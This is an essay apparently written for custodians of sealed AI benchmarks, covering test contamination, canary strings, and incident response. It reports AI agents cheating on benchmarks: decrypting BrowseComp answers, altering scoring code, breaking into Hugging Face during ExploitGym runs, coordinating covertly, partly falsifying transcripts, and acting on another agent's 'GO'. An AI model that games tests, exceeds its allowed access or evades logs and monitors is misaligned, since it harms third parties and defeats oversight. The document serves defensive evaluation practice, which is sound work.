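Her request is natural but premature, because once the lawyer deletes the email, it becomes much harder to check whether he opened the attachment or an AI assistant read it to summarise his inbox. The custodian should ask him to leave the file alone while the developer's IT staff lock it and save the record of who opened it. The email should be deleted only after that. If the record shows that neither a person nor a program read the file, the custodian could reasonably keep using the prompts and write down why. If there is no record, the custodian should count all 60 prompts as exposed.

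Developers also mishandle test material. Anthropic originally reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), it had also trained the model on the public test puzzles, and one of its charts showed scores on that test set. Anthropic replaced those scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. The test puzzles were public, so this did not count as opening a sealed set. Anthropic could correct the chart within days only because someone else had withheld a set of puzzles.

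### Test items in training data

Sometimes a developer suspects contamination but has no clean score to report instead. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79 percent on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Anthropic published the score in the model's *System Card* (2026) with a warning that contamination may have inflated it.

Many test-makers try to keep their test files out of training data by planting a canary string, a long random marker, in them. A developer can search its training data for the marker and discard every document that contains it. Outsiders cannot search the data, but they can give a model the first half of the marker and see whether it produces the rest. If the second half has 16 characters, each a random digit or a letter from a to f, a blind guess would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts, so a model that completes the marker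 was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

A model that can complete a canary string may have learned it from an article about contamination that quoted it, rather than from the test itself. A failed completion is even weaker evidence that the test was absent from the training data, because the string may have appeared there too few times for the model to memorise it.

The marker also has to stay with the text. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum will leave the marker out, as will a contractor who rewords 200 questions to make training examples. The contractor may even think the examples are new material.

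A custodian could trace a leaked file to a particular copy of the test, such as the auditor's or the reading room's, by putting a different canary string in each copy. The string should be in the file but outside the prompt, since a model that reads it could recognise the prompt as a test.

### Models that look up the answers

A canary string does not stop a model from looking up answers during the test. NIST describes several cases found by other evaluators. Scale AI found that models with search tools were looking up benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, including many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. METR saw models change the tests or scoring code used to mark their work. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models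 cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. A custodian can use this definition without determining what the model understood, because the score is wrong either way. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they effectively penalise models that stick to the task.

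In the BrowseComp case, the model broke no stated rule. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The answers are available online in encrypted form, which keeps them out of ordinary search results. But they were never sealed in the strict sense, because the password is in the public source code.

Anthropic ran BrowseComp on a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents (copies of the model that can use tools over many steps). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, on two questions the model searched at length without success, worked out which benchmark it was taking, and decrypted the answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases it spent its effort on finding the benchmark and never gave a usable answer, so an attempt to cheat can also lower a score.

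Anthropic found the problem after publishing its results, when it ran an improved cheating detector. It disclosed the finding in a blog post and corrected the scores on 6 March 2026. The detector flagged 11 answers from the team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. For a single agent, Anthropic instead marked three flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

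Rerunning the questions seems better than marking the answers wrong. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers wrong, the score would have dropped to 85.94 percent, although the model could answer most of those questions without unauthorised access. When Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, only 5 of 11 answers were still right.

These corrections are small. I worry more about the 18 runs that independently arrived at the same strategy, because a more capable model would presumably fail at it less often. Anthropic did not class the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had restricted the model's search. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also has a machine-written entry on the case, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). A monitor like this could also list openings of sealed tests.

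### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with reduced safeguards, and the research model did most of the damage. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of these may be impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat.

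OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI reported that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also took private files from CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, and one agent read ten protected rows of another evaluation dataset. Agents then copied some of the private data into public datasets.

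This was an opening even though no OpenAI employee had asked for the files. Agents downloaded one of the CyberGym files to OpenAI's research environment, which left OpenAI holding someone else's private test material. Other companies also use CyberGym. Anthropic, for example, reported a score of 66 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's two accounts describe in detail how it contained the breach, but they include no plan to replace the CyberGym material or add a note to anyone's scores.

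METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had developed a cheat within four hours, and it produced valid answers for every ExploitGym task. But they had read that the scorer also checked how a model had found its answer, and they spent days trying to get round that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

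OpenAI therefore says that none of this improved the agents' score. That is probably true of the break-in. But the answers the agents had worked out in the first few hours could have passed anyway, so nobody should use the results of these runs as a measure of skill.

OpenAI staff had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

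The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's systems raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

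OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day of the alert. By the end of 20 July it had blocked new runs and withdrawn the test from its internal list of evaluations. Over the following days it locked away the research model's weights and stopped training that model and others derived from it. Two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

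### What access logs catch

An access log records which account opened which file and when. It can show access by someone not on the approved list, a download at three in the morning, or an account that suddenly opens 300 items. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a similar signal, unusual requests linked to accounts on an internal service.

Logs are less useful for identifying who used an account. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for that service, which makes it harder to tell one agent's actions from another's. An intruder using a stolen staff password appears in the log as that member of staff. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. File logs also can't record what people disclose in conversation.

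A model may also falsify the record of its own actions. METR found small-scale falsification by agents in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. Still, a custodian should not rely on a model's transcript alone to establish what the model did. The custodian should also keep an access log on a machine that the model cannot reach, and compare the transcript against it.

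### Responding to a breach

After an unauthorised opening, the custodian and the developer should contain the breach, preserve the evidence, identify the exposed items, suspend the affected scores, notify the people concerned, and have someone outside the developer investigate.

Stopping a test should be easier than letting it continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run and did not think they had one. For OpenAI's most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run. A custodian could adopt the same 30-minute limit and let any duty officer stop a test alone, but require a second person to approve a restart.

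Containment can destroy evidence. Rebuilding the crashed service in July wiped the agents' message board, but OpenAI had preserved the old storage first. The developer should restrict access to the transcripts of the affected runs, because they may contain stolen test items and could otherwise end up in training data.

The custodian should start by listing every item that may have been exposed, then remove items as evidence rules them out. In the BrowseComp case, the agents gained from the decrypted key on only two questions, but the model had decrypted all 1,266 answers. A custodian that counted only the answers a model submitted would miss nearly all of the exposure.

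Until that list is ready, the custodian should mark the scores as "under review" and leave the old figures visible. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores without suspending them first, which was reasonable for a change of a quarter of a point. Skipping the suspension would be harder to defend when nobody yet knows how much of the test has leaked.

After unauthorised access, the custodian can notify the same people as after an authorised opening, but sooner, because no approver knew about it in advance. The custodian may also have to find out who owns the material. The CyberGym files were in a user's account on Hugging Face, so notifying Hugging Face would not necessarily alert the people who run the benchmark.

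### Who investigates

A developer investigating its own breach has an interest in finding that the breach was small. OpenAI was unusually open in bringing in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

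The terms still favoured OpenAI. It set the dates the investigation covered, which left out the later intrusion into its own systems, and it could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while drafting, it had worried that the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had influenced some of its judgement calls. The researchers had so much text to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

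In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the terms and wanted access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, secured by law if necessary. METR wants deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that these could take weeks or months.

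For a sealed test, the custodian and developer could agree on the terms of any investigation before the first run, when neither knows whose reputation the findings might hurt. The investigator should choose the dates to examine, receive both sides' logs, and publish without the developer's approval. The developer could ask for redactions only to protect security, personal data or trade secrets, and the investigator would note each one. If the custodian caused the leak, the investigator should be independent of the custodian too.

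### Why a model cannot authorise its own access

During the July break-in, one agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted in its written reasoning that this was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The second agent had no authority to approve an opening, because only people appointed by the custodian can do that. Messages from other models under test do not count as approval, however official they look and even if 700 agents agree. A clinical trial may let a treating doctor break the code alone, but the doctor is acting for a patient and could lose their licence. A model under test, like the developer, has a conflict of interest because the score measures its own performance, and nobody can usefully hold it to account afterwards.

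Some of the agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is encouraging, but a custodian cannot rely on agents to do this.

If a task is broken, a model should still be able to report the problem and stop, so that a person can decide what happens next. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for doing this.

### Where approval is not enough

An approval procedure only restrains people who seek permission. The employee with the wrong attachment didn't think she needed it, and no one decides whether a model may use a password it finds in public code. Human approval does not always help either. On 27 June, the people on call at OpenAI looked at the evidence and let the run continue.

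The custodian needs barriers that stop people and AI agents who never request access. It can keep the answers and grading code on a machine that the test computer cannot reach, and grade the work after the run ends. Splitting the key among several people would prevent one careless employee from exposing the stored items. These measures would have stopped the BrowseComp lookup, though an agent that can break into other companies' systems might get past some of them.

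Better tests would also help. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also cheated outside hacking tests, on tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade Research, quoted in Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*, was worried because this suggests a more general habit of cheating.

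The spreadsheet task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. A custodian could catch many such faults by having a person attempt each task first, with exactly the tools the model will have.
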